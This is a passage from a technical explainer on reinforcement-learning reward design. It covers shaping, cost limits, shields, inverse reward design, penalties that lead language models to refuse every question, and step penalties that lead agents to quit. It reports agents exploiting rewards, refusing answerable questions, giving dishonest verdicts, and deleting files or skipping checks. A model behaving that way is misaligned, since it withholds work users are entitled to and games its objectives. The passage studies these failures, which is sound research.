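because all the potentials in between cancel out. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot change this amount, so every policy from that starting state gains or loses equally and the best policy stays the best.

Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose the potential rises by 10 per square and the designer sets it to zero after deliveries and falls, but not after time-outs. The shaping then makes the robot aloof, because the robot keeps 40 points if it parks on square 5 until time runs out but gets 10 if it makes a delivery.

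Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, so it can help with a learning failure but not with a misspecified reward. The classroom exercise with the pits shows both cases. When a pit was worth 5 points, agents kept entering it, although the goal was worth more. Suppose the designer sets the potential of each square to the value of going from there to the goal. On a square next to a pit and five moves from the goal, the potential is 7.77. With shaping, a step towards the goal earns 0 in total, while a step into the pit earns 5 − 7.77 = −2.77. The agent no longer has to reach the goal to learn that the pit is a mistake. If the pit is worth 20 points, stepping into it earns 12.23 even with shaping, and the agent will still learn to enter it.

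Designers seldom know these values, so they have to guess. A bad guess does not change the best policy, but it can misdirect early exploration and slow learning.

### A limit on harm

Designers may know how much harm they can accept without knowing which penalty will produce it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can check this before training. They recommend constrained reinforcement learning, which counts harm separately as a cost and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within a limit d:

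maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The usual method subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, called the multiplier. Training adjusts the multiplier after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

Here η is the step size. Suppose the limit is 0.02 collisions per episode, η is 50 and the multiplier is 10. If the agent averages 0.10 collisions per episode, the multiplier rises to 10 + 50 × 0.08 = 14. If it then stops colliding, the next update lowers the multiplier to 14 − 50 × 0.02 = 13. The penalty therefore grows while the agent exceeds the collision limit and shrinks while it is safer than the limit requires.

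The multiplier may never settle. Suppose the corridor robot has the same limit for falls, and the multiplier replaces its fall penalty. When the multiplier is below the break-even value of 90, the best policy is to cross every time, which causes 0.10 falls per episode and raises the multiplier by 4 at each update. Above 90, the best policy is to wait, which lowers it by 1. If the robot always learned the best policy between updates, it would cross in about one batch out of five. It would average exactly 0.02 falls per episode over training, but in any one batch it would be either too reckless or completely timid, and a designer who stopped training would get one of those two policies. The policy that best meets the limit crosses at random on one trip in five.

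OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made it easier to compare such methods. It has 18 environments in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues found, to their surprise, that adjustable multipliers did better there than Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that calculates the penalty from scratch at each update. One of their rules for comparing agents ranks every agent that meets the limit on harm above every agent that exceeds it. An agent that avoids harm by doing nothing therefore ranks above one that finishes the task but slightly exceeds the limit.

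Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared newer methods on six game-like tasks with first-person images, each at three levels of difficulty. These are the results for two tasks at the middle level, both with a cost limit of 5:

| Method | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Detonator's Dilemma: reward | Detonator's Dilemma: cost |
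|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or limit | 61.94 | 62.22 | 40.09 | 19.63 |
| Penalty inside the reward | 0.01 | 0.03 | 40.37 | 15.56 |
| Standard multiplier | 28.75 | 5.72 | 19.57 | 5.34 |
| Yu and colleagues' multiplier | 44.02 | 4.67 | 22.72 | 4.19 |
| Human players | 34.72 | 1.22 | 34.66 | 3.09 |

When the penalty was part of the reward, the agent did almost nothing in one task and caused three times the permitted harm in the other. Training with either multiplier kept the harm close to the limit or below it. But in Detonator's Dilemma, people earned much more reward while causing less harm, so neither agent trained with a multiplier had found the best policy within the limit.

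The new multiplier rises gradually and can start before the average cost reaches the limit. In a test with a simulated walking robot, the cost exceeded the limit in 6.7 percent of the training records with the new multiplier and 38.7 percent with the standard one. The final rewards were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. The new multiplier changed more from one update to the next, which suggests that the standard one had been reacting too slowly.

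An agent may earn a low reward under a cost limit because the task is too hard, rather than because the agent is timid. At the hardest level of a task called Armament Burden, the new method earned 2.87, compared with 9.00 for people, and used only 2.85 of a permitted cost of 50. Even with no limit, an agent earned only 1.99, at a cost of 118, so the task was probably too hard for these agents to learn.

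The limit itself can make an agent timid. If it is zero, the multiplier can never fall, so an accident early in training raises it permanently. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes its strict limit to 0.1 by default to prevent overly conservative policies. A limit also does not cover harms that the designer left out of the cost function. For example, the simulated cars that swerved round the stop line would have met any limit on crossing it.

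### Ranking harm above reward

Designers who do not want any amount of reward to make up for harm can rank the two objectives instead of adding them. Alcaraz's taxi estimates future rule violations and future reward separately for each action. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

In one of Alcaraz's examples, the taxi is near a waiting passenger. Stopping on the road is worth 100 points and driving to a parking spot at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each breaks a rule. Driving there at 50 km/h is worth 60 points and at 30 km/h is worth 40, and neither breaks a rule, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h.

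This works well because the taxi has a harmless way to do its job. Strict ranking makes an agent idle when every useful action carries some risk and doing nothing carries none. Without a side passage, the corridor robot would wait even if a delivery were worth a million points and the chance of a fall were one in a million. Estimation errors can have a similar effect, because a tiny difference in the estimates for two equally safe actions is enough to rule one out.

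Alcaraz adds a tolerance δ and keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and are worth 10, 15 and 20 points. Ranking strictly by violations selects the first, while a tolerance of 0.3 also allows the second. In one test, a taxi with a tolerance of one violation took a forbidden shortcut over the pavement to earn more reward.

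The tolerance applies to each decision separately, so small risks can add up. If the estimates assume safe choices from the next step onwards, a robot with a tolerance of 0.1 may pass one stairwell after another. Passing ten stairwells with a 10 percent risk of falling at each would give it a 65 percent chance of falling.

Ranking also does not prevent harm while the agent is still learning the estimates. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes in a review of such methods that even algorithms proven to converge may be unsafe during training.

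### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's options and blocks the ones that are too dangerous. In Könighofer and colleagues' Snake game, the shield calculated the lowest chance of a collision that the snake could still achieve within a fixed number of steps after each possible turn. A strict shield blocked every turn for which this chance was above 1 percent. If all the turns were above that limit, it allowed only the safest one.

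The researchers tested this on the reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake. They trained it with and without a shield, then had each version play 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 with none:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and a penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
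| Lenient shield and a penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences could be due to chance. Without it, the agent trained behind a strict shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield. The strictly shielded agent had not experienced the collisions it needed to learn from. A penalty of 100 for each blocked action only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too long before the collision for the agent to learn what was dangerous.

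A designer who trains an agent with a shield should therefore keep using the shield after training. A strict shield can also make an agent timid. A more cautious snake earned most of its points from apples, but the shield blocked apples with even a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. In the corridor, a shield that blocks any risk above 5 percent would keep the robot away from the stairwell whatever its rewards were, because waiting is always allowed.

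Another option is to hand control to an expert. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute a "fear" signal from the predicted harm and the uncertainty of that prediction. If the signal exceeds a threshold, a person or another program takes over the car. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert steps in sooner. The agent then learns by imitating what the expert did, which gives it experience it would not get with a shield. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations with similar task performance, but the method needs an expert that can take over in time.

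### Treating the written reward as evidence

Every remedy so far relies on the designer to list the possible harms. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the designer forgets one. In its example, a simulated robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer doesn't think of lava, and the training environment has none. A robot that optimises the reward exactly as written may then drive through lava after training.

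Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ])

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w* is the set that expresses what the designer wants. E[w* · φ] is the expected reward, under the true weights, of the behaviour that the written weights produce in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Since training contained no lava, rewards that penalise it heavily fit the evidence as well as rewards that ignore it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and chooses the route whose worst-case reward is highest.

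Suppose a shortcut over one square of unknown terrain saves 3 points, and the square could be worth anything from −10 to 10. In the worst case the shortcut loses 7 points, so the robot goes round, even if the square is actually harmless or valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". In one version of the method, a robot that is very uncertain about the rewards stays where it is. An observer would call this timid, but more training in the original environment would not change it.

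In the experiments, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. But the main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The experiments are good evidence that the method avoids an unforeseen hazard, but they provide little evidence about how much of the task the robot gives up.

Asking the designer can remove some of this caution. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot search for test environments where the designer's answer would be most informative about the true reward. The designer looks at each one and revises the reward. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simulated car, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than picking test cases at random or by difficulty. It also found near misses that a count of collisions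 would leave out. The method works only if the possible test environments include the kind of terrain the robot will later meet.

### Switching margins

Requiring a minimum gain before each switch may be enough to stop an agent from changing repeatedly between two good plans. Suppose a robot has two equally good routes, and its estimate of each can be wrong by up to 0.2 points. The estimates can then differ by as much as 0.4 in either direction, and the robot may keep turning round. If it switches only when the other route appears better by more than 0.5, it will stay on its first route.

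*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a training penalty for switching between options, which are learned plans that last for several steps. It shows that the penalty sets how much better a new option must be before the agent switches.

The margin can also keep an agent on a bad plan. In the example, the robot might stay on a route that is 0.9 points worse, because errors of 0.4 could make the gap look like 0.5. One solution is to add up the losses over time. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) analyses a policy that repeats an action until the total expected loss reaches the switching cost. With a cost of 0.5 and a loss of 0.05 per step, the agent would switch after about ten steps.

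*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead bases the margin on how much better the current option is than the best alternative, so the agent isn't tied to a plan that is no longer the best. However, the margin is close to zero when two options are nearly equal, which is when an agent is most likely to switch back and forth between them.

Margins do not help an agent that hesitates because it expects a poor return from every action, like the one on the island. If waiting counts as a plan, a margin can make the hesitation worse, because the expected return from moving must then exceed that from waiting by the margin before the agent starts. It is safer to apply the margin only to switches between plans that make progress.

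### Repairing a single situation

Sometimes an agent behaves well except in one situation, and retraining it completely could disturb the rest of its behaviour. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system that lets players correct a bot that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros*. In one example, a reckless bot always runs into an enemy and dies. The player picks out the relevant features of the situation, suggests an action such as jumping to the right, and sets a goal such as killing the enemy. The bot practises in a small environment with those features, and the system then changes its policy wherever they occur. This takes between 5 and 30 seconds.

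In a test with 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, participants could find and repair faults this way. However, the selected features may leave out something important. If the player mentions the enemy but not a nearby cliff, the bot may learn to jump in places where jumping is fatal. The designer should therefore test the repair in other situations that share the selected features.

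### From diagnosis to remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is on the wrong side of the break-even point | Change the ratio of rewards and redo the sums | The opposite fault appears |
| Waiting is free | Add a small cost for every step | The agent takes dangerous shortcuts or crashes on purpose |
| The agent has not found the goal | Add potential-based shaping | A poor potential slows learning, and a non-zero one at the end changes the best policy |
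| The agent allows for its own random moves | Reduce exploration during further training | The agent stops exploring before it has found the best route |
| The agent gave up after early bad luck | Force a fixed number of attempts | More harm occurs during training |
| A stored memory or fear signal outlasts the danger | Delete or retrain it | The agent also loses warnings that are still useful |
| The objective gives too much weight to the worst episodes | Retrain with less weight on them | Rare harms become more common |
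| The designer knows the acceptable rate of harm but not the right penalty | Set a limit and let a multiplier adjust | The agent alternates between extremes, or idles if the limit is too strict |
| No reward should make up for harm | Rank harm above reward | The agent idles if every useful action carries a risk |
| Harm during training is unacceptable | Use a shield and keep it after training | The agent is reckless without it, or timid if it is too strict |
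| The new environment contains something the designer did not consider | Treat the reward as evidence and ask the designer about new cases | The agent avoids harmless or useful things |
| The agent alternates between nearly equal plans | Require a minimum gain before switching | The agent stays too long with a plan that has become worse |
| The fault occurs in only one kind of situation | Retrain the agent for that situation | The change spreads to situations that only look similar |

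## Penalising wrong answers in language models

Language models sometimes make up an answer when they don't have one, which researchers call hallucination. The usual scoring encourages this because a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". Kalai and others made this argument in 2025 and proposed taking points off for wrong answers, so that abstaining is sometimes the better choice.

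### The abstention threshold

Under the proposed rule, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ, and abstaining 0. If the model's answer has a chance q of being right, its expected score is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

The expected value of answering is positive when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the best policy answers above that threshold and abstains below it. This threshold comes from the break-even calculation for a goal worth 1 and an alternative worth 0.

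| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

With λ = 4.5, an answer that is 70 percent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65. At 90 percent, the expected score is 0.45.

Telling a model about the penalty has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. Several groups have therefore used the rule as a training reward.

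### How training can end in refusal

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that training a language model with a penalty for wrong answers can drive it towards refusing every question, including those it would almost always get right. The paper describes the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. For each question, the model computes a number v and answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). It answers half the time at v = 0, 88 percent of the time at v = 2 and about once in a thousand times at v = −7.

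The expected score on a question is σ(v) × m, where m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score for answering. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of σ(v) × m with respect to v, which is σ′(v) × m, with σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

Most training of this kind also has an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Che and colleagues show that the anchor's pull on the gate contains the same factor:

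change in v ∝ σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the original model's value of v. The factor σ′(v) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no reward signal to start again or pull back towards its original behaviour.

The shrinking factor would only slow learning if each question had its own gate, because the gates of easy questions would never start to close. The collapse needs three conditions at once:

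- **Answering everything loses points.** The average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ).
- **Abstaining is an action.** The model can choose it during training.
- **The questions share a readout of limited range.** The model sets every gate from the same internal signal plus a common offset, so closing the gate on hard questions also tends to close it on easy ones.

Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model has a 25 percent chance of answering correctly on the 80 percent of training questions that are hard and a 95 percent chance on the rest, which are easy. The expected score is −3.125 for answering a hard question and 0.725 for answering an easy one. If the model answers everything, it averages 0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 = −2.355 points per question. The hard questions push the common offset down much more strongly than the easy ones push it up.

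The anchor is too weak to stop the model from refusing every question. If the original model answers 88 percent of the time, refusing everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the anchor subtracts only 0.02 points per question, while refusing gains more than 2 points. A bonus for random behaviour also fades as the model answers less often. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would keep the model answering at a rate roughly proportional to β, but the standard anchor does not do this.

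### Why the reward curve improves

In this example, the best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145 points. Refusing every question averages 0, so a model that does this has failed to learn the best policy. But a model that goes from answering every question to refusing every question still raises its average reward from −2.355 to 0, which is 94 percent of the possible improvement.

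Che and colleagues show that the average loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time. The reward curve therefore rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would if training were going well. To check whether the model is instead learning to refuse, a designer can also plot the share of questions answered, with a separate line for questions the model could answer before training. A reward that levels off just below zero is another warning sign, because always refusing scores zero.

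The model can eventually recover, because a growing share of the few answers it still gives are correct, but this can take far longer than any normal training run.

### Reporting confidence instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after αY is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. For a 70 percent chance, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average and reporting 1 scores 0.70. The slope with respect to c is 2(q − c), which does not vanish when the reported confidence is low.

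After training, the system shows an answer only if the reported confidence c is above the threshold λ/(1 + λ), and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". The designer can change λ without retraining the model.

The αY term is there because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 0.3 averages 0.79, but one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets a perfect 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1. They use 2, which raises the first model's average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1.

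### Simulations and tests on language models

Che and colleagues first compared the two methods in a simulation. The simulated model had a 90 percent chance on half of the questions and a 20 percent chance on the other half, and a noisy internal signal of which kind it was facing. With λ = 4.5, it answered the following shares of questions after training:

| Quality of the signal | Optimal | Action-level (abstaining is an action) | Report-level (confidence report) |
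|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

With the strong signal, the report-level method averaged 0.194 points per question, out of a possible 0.199. With λ = 1, average accuracy was 55 percent, above the 50 percent threshold, and neither method collapsed.

The two methods had different anchors because the usual anchor compares action probabilities, which a confidence report doesn't have. The usual anchor was part of the problem. When the researchers gave the action-level method an anchor on the model's parameters instead, it answered 23.4 percent of questions with the medium signal and 46.8 percent with the strong one, but still none with the weak one.

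The live tests used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on short trivia questions. The model had a 15 to 35 percent chance of answering correctly on 80 percent of the training questions, and at least a 90 percent chance on the rest. It had to begin each response with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer.

They trained the version with 1.5 billion parameters three times and tested it on 500 easy questions that it had not seen in training. In every run, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

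An ablation (a repeat of the experiment with one part removed) showed that the penalties on hard questions had closed the gate on easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the anchor and the same random numbers, the median probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient, which is the signal that changes the model's parameters, had a size of zero, against 108 in the comparison run. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed models was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

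The 7-billion-parameter version was already cautious. When allowed to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps, stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered to a median of 1.0 by about step 7,900. The average reached only 0.65, so many easy questions still went unanswered. Che and colleagues trained this model only once, so the recovery could be due to its size or to chance.

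With the confidence report, the smaller model answered between 78 and 81 percent of the easy questions, up from 47 percent. The larger model reached 98 percent, again in a single run. The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, so the tests don't show whether confidence stated in words by the model would work as well. The researchers also chose a training mixture on which answering everything lost points. The tests show that the collapse can happen in a real model, but not how often it happens in ordinary projects.

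### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Many projects train language models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division can cancel the effect of the designer's penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose a group has eight responses, seven of which abstain, and the eighth is a wrong answer. With λ = 4.5, the average reward is −0.5625 and the standard deviation is 1.488, so the wrong answer gets

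(−4.5 + 0.5625) / 1.488 = −2.65

The eighth response would also get −2.65 with λ = 1 or λ = 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If it were correct, it would get +2.65. The average push towards answering is therefore 2.65q − 2.65(1 − q) = 2.65(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. This means the model learns with a threshold of 0.50 instead of the 0.82 the designer set.

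Che and colleagues show that this happens when the model answers so rarely that a group seldom contains more than one answer. When answers are more common, the division changes how fast the model learns but not the threshold. If the model has a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly and λ = 4.5, training discourages answering while answers are common and encourages it once they are rare. The model can settle at roughly one answer per group, so the group size, not λ, determines how often it answers. For questions with a chance below one half, training still pushes the model to refuse.

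Subtracting the average without dividing keeps the penalty. In the same groups of eight, a wrong answer gets −3.94 and a correct one 0.875, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Another common technique, discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, does not help. Che and colleagues prove that, without an anchor, the expected collapse takes the same number of sampled responses with or without this resampling.

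He, He and colleagues (2026) find in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the division removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two different rewards, such as a group of wrong answers and abstentions. Groups that contained all three outcomes (correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions) were rare in their training. They wanted a single model to follow an accuracy target stated in the prompt, so they set the penalty λ to target / (1 − target), which is 9 for a target of 0.9. With the division, the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. Without it, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19 to 49 percent. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68 to 81 percent, still below the 0.9 target.

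Removing the division alone was not enough. Training with the full penalties was unstable because a few groups with high targets dominated the updates. When He and colleagues scaled the rewards down at high targets from the start, the target again had no effect on the model's behaviour. They got the best balance by starting with the full penalties and scaling them down gradually.

### When penalties did and did not lead to refusal

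Designers can check the first of the three conditions before training. A model with accuracy a that answers everything breaks even when the penalty λ is a / (1 − a), and any larger penalty puts it at risk.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a penalty sweep around this point. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and was right on 70.1 percent of school mathematics problems when it answered, so its break-even penalty was 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps without dividing by the standard deviation:

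| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed | Runs | Share of problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.87 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

With a penalty of 2.93, answering every problem lost points at first, but the model's accuracy passed 75 percent within 40 steps and it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.36, its accuracy reached only 77 and 80 percent in the two runs before it stopped answering. It eventually refused even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. This model wrote "I don't know" on the final line of its response, so the shift to refusing does not depend on the special first symbol used in Che and colleagues' tests.

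Mohamadi and colleagues got more selective behaviour from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which they trained on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model gave wrong answers less than 2 percent of the time, and abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10 percent by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. A designer who stopped the penalty-10 run at step 80 would have put it in the same category as the penalty-20 run.

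The results on competition mathematics fit the theory less neatly. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained without a penalty, was right 88.6 percent of the time, so it would have broken even at a penalty of about 7.8. With a penalty of 10, answering everything would have had an expected loss of about 0.25 points per problem, yet the model trained with that penalty abstained on only 34 percent of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 percent. The expected loss may have been too small to make the model abstain on every problem before it learned which ones to skip.

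Reports of training with a penalty of 1 also differ. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" on factual questions. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, as it should if the model is learning to be selective. Both used GRPO, but with λ = 1 the designed threshold is already one half, so the division does not move it. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because its training questions were easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining. The questions in *KARL* may have been harder for its model, although neither paper tests this explanation.

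He et al. used penalties of up to 9 without a collapse, but they mixed high targets with low ones. Their model was right on 58 percent of the test questions. By a rough calculation, a model with that accuracy would about break even at the start of training if it answered every question, and would gain points later, once the scaling had reduced the largest penalties. The first condition may therefore never have held for long.

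*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) studies a more general reward, which gives some credit for a safe fallback. It proves that the gradient vanishes as a model comes to choose any one outcome almost every time. In its experiments, the worst runs produced models that either always used the fallback or never learned to use it.

A badly chosen reward can still produce sensible behaviour if training stops before the model reaches the policy that maximises it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a correct answer and an abstention each earned 1 point, and a wrong answer earned 0, so abstaining on every question would have earned full marks. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and the accuracy of its remaining answers on one set of trivia questions rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. Abstaining gained nothing on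 questions the model already got right, and the paper explains the result as the smallest change from the original model that raised the reward.

Where action-level training does not collapse, it can match or beat reported confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues found that it scored higher than reported confidence on competition mathematics whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. A comparison by He and colleagues used eight sets of questions and a score that averages over different accuracy targets. With 4 billion parameters, reported confidence scored 0.235 and action-level training 0.214. With 30 billion, reported confidence scored 0.236 and action-level training 0.261. Their confidence model reported only multiples of 0.1, so it could not distinguish a target of 0.82 from one of 0.88. Neither comparison used exactly the scoring that Che and colleagues recommend.

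Another way to avoid a collapse is to train the model under an easier reward first, much as Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a low collision penalty for cars. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task in which a model was always rewarded for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from some rules. Showing that the statement did not follow earned 1.39 times as much, but only if a checker accepted the demonstration, and the model succeeded 66 percent of the time. When the model was trained directly on this reward, its rate of honest verdicts on statements that did not follow fell to between 4 and 15 percent, and ended at 20 to 47 percent. Adding a first stage that rewarded only demonstrations the checker accepted raised the model's success rate to 77 percent. Its rate of honest verdicts then never fell below 67 percent under the original reward in any of three runs,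 although all three started from the same improved model.

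## Penalising and rewarding the actions of language-model agents

A language model that answers a trivia question acts once, so a score for the answer covers everything it did. A language-model agent may run dozens of commands, edit files or phone companies before it finishes. If the designer rewards only the result, the agent may learn to delete files or skip a security check along the way, but it may learn to do nothing if those actions are penalised.

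### Separate signals for results and actions

*RLVP* deals with rules that an agent can break without failing its task. For example, an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf should not call outside business hours, but it may settle a billing dispute whether or not it follows this rule. Rewarding the agent for settling disputes can't teach it the rule, and may encourage it to break the rule if doing so is quicker.

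The proposed method uses both the usual outcome reward at the end of the episode and points for individual actions. A program checks each action against a list of rules. It subtracts λ points if the action breaks a rule and adds β points if it fulfils one, such as by completing a required identity check. Training applies these points to the action itself, not to the whole episode.

The action channel lets the agent learn even when every attempt has the same outcome. Training of this kind, like GRPO, compares each attempt with its group's average. Suppose four attempts to repair a program all fail, and one also deletes a file. All four get an outcome reward of 0, which is also the average, so the agent learns nothing from the outcome reward. With a penalty of 1 for deleting a file, the average on the action channel is −0.25. The attempt that deleted the file is 0.75 below the average and the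 others are 0.25 above it, so training makes the deletion less likely.

*RLVP* expresses this through the variance of the rewards within a group:

Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w² Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ)

Here O is the outcome reward, Φ is the score for actions and w is the weight on Φ. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, and the agent can learn only from the action score. For an agent that nearly always fails, the penalty may therefore be the only learning signal, however large the outcome reward is.

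### The inaction trap

Suppose an agent runs ten commands per task, each with a 10 percent chance of breaking a rule, and each violation has a penalty of 1. With no other reward, working has an expected return of −1, and stopping at once has a return of 0. If the reward for success is 10 and the agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, the expected return from working is 3 − 1 = 2. If it succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the expected return is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so stopping is better.

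*RLVP* tested five training signals on a 30-billion-parameter model that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Each signal had three training runs:

| Signal | Runs that kept proving theorems |
|---|---|
| Credit for any valid step | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress towards the proof | 3 of 3 |
| Credit for progress, but only if the proof succeeds in the end | 3 of 3 |
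| Penalty for rejected steps, with a credit | 1 of 3 |
| Penalty for rejected steps only | 0 of 3 |

With only the penalty, success fell to essentially zero in every run, because a model can avoid having steps rejected by attempting none. When a credit was added, one run recovered fully and the other two stayed at zero. Results varied so much between runs that *RLVP* relies only on which runs avoided this collapse. None of the five signals combined the same penalty with only an outcome reward, so the evidence that an outcome reward prevents the collapse comes from the paper's other experiments.

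The trap also appeared in simulated airline customer service. Under generic rules, such as confirming before making a change, the agent learned within a few rounds of training not to make the risky changes at all. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not have this effect, because a correct change requires the lookup anyway. They still did no better than the outcome reward alone, because most of the difficulty was working out what the customer wanted.

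### Four design rules

*RLVP* draws four rules from these experiments:

- **Penalise specific actions that a program can check, not a lack of progress.** The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- **Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should only affect how the agent does its task.
- **Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies.** The agent then learns what to do as well as what to avoid.
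- **Make sure the agent can find the compliant action and cannot fake it.** A credit has no effect on an action that the agent never tries.

A step penalty discourages idleness in the corridor robot because the robot keeps losing points while it waits for time to run out. A language-model agent can often end the episode itself, so a penalty for every step gives it a reason to quit immediately. This difference explains why the advice about lack of progress seems to conflict with using a step penalty.

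A test with a protected file shows why the agent must be able to find the right action. The agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to the protected one. If it skipped either step, the system reported that the write had succeeded, but nothing was written. Every method that relied on rewards alone had zero success, because the agent never read the access file and so never earned credit for it. After the researchers added a single demonstration to the training, the agent succeeded every time.

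Credits for partial progress have the same limitation. When a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts at software repair, none passed a single hidden test, so a credit for the share of tests passed would have been zero every time. A designer can check for this by running a few attempts before training. In theorem proving, where partial progress was common, a credit for it cut the training a 4-billion-parameter model needed to reach 90 percent success from 7.0 rounds to 4.4.

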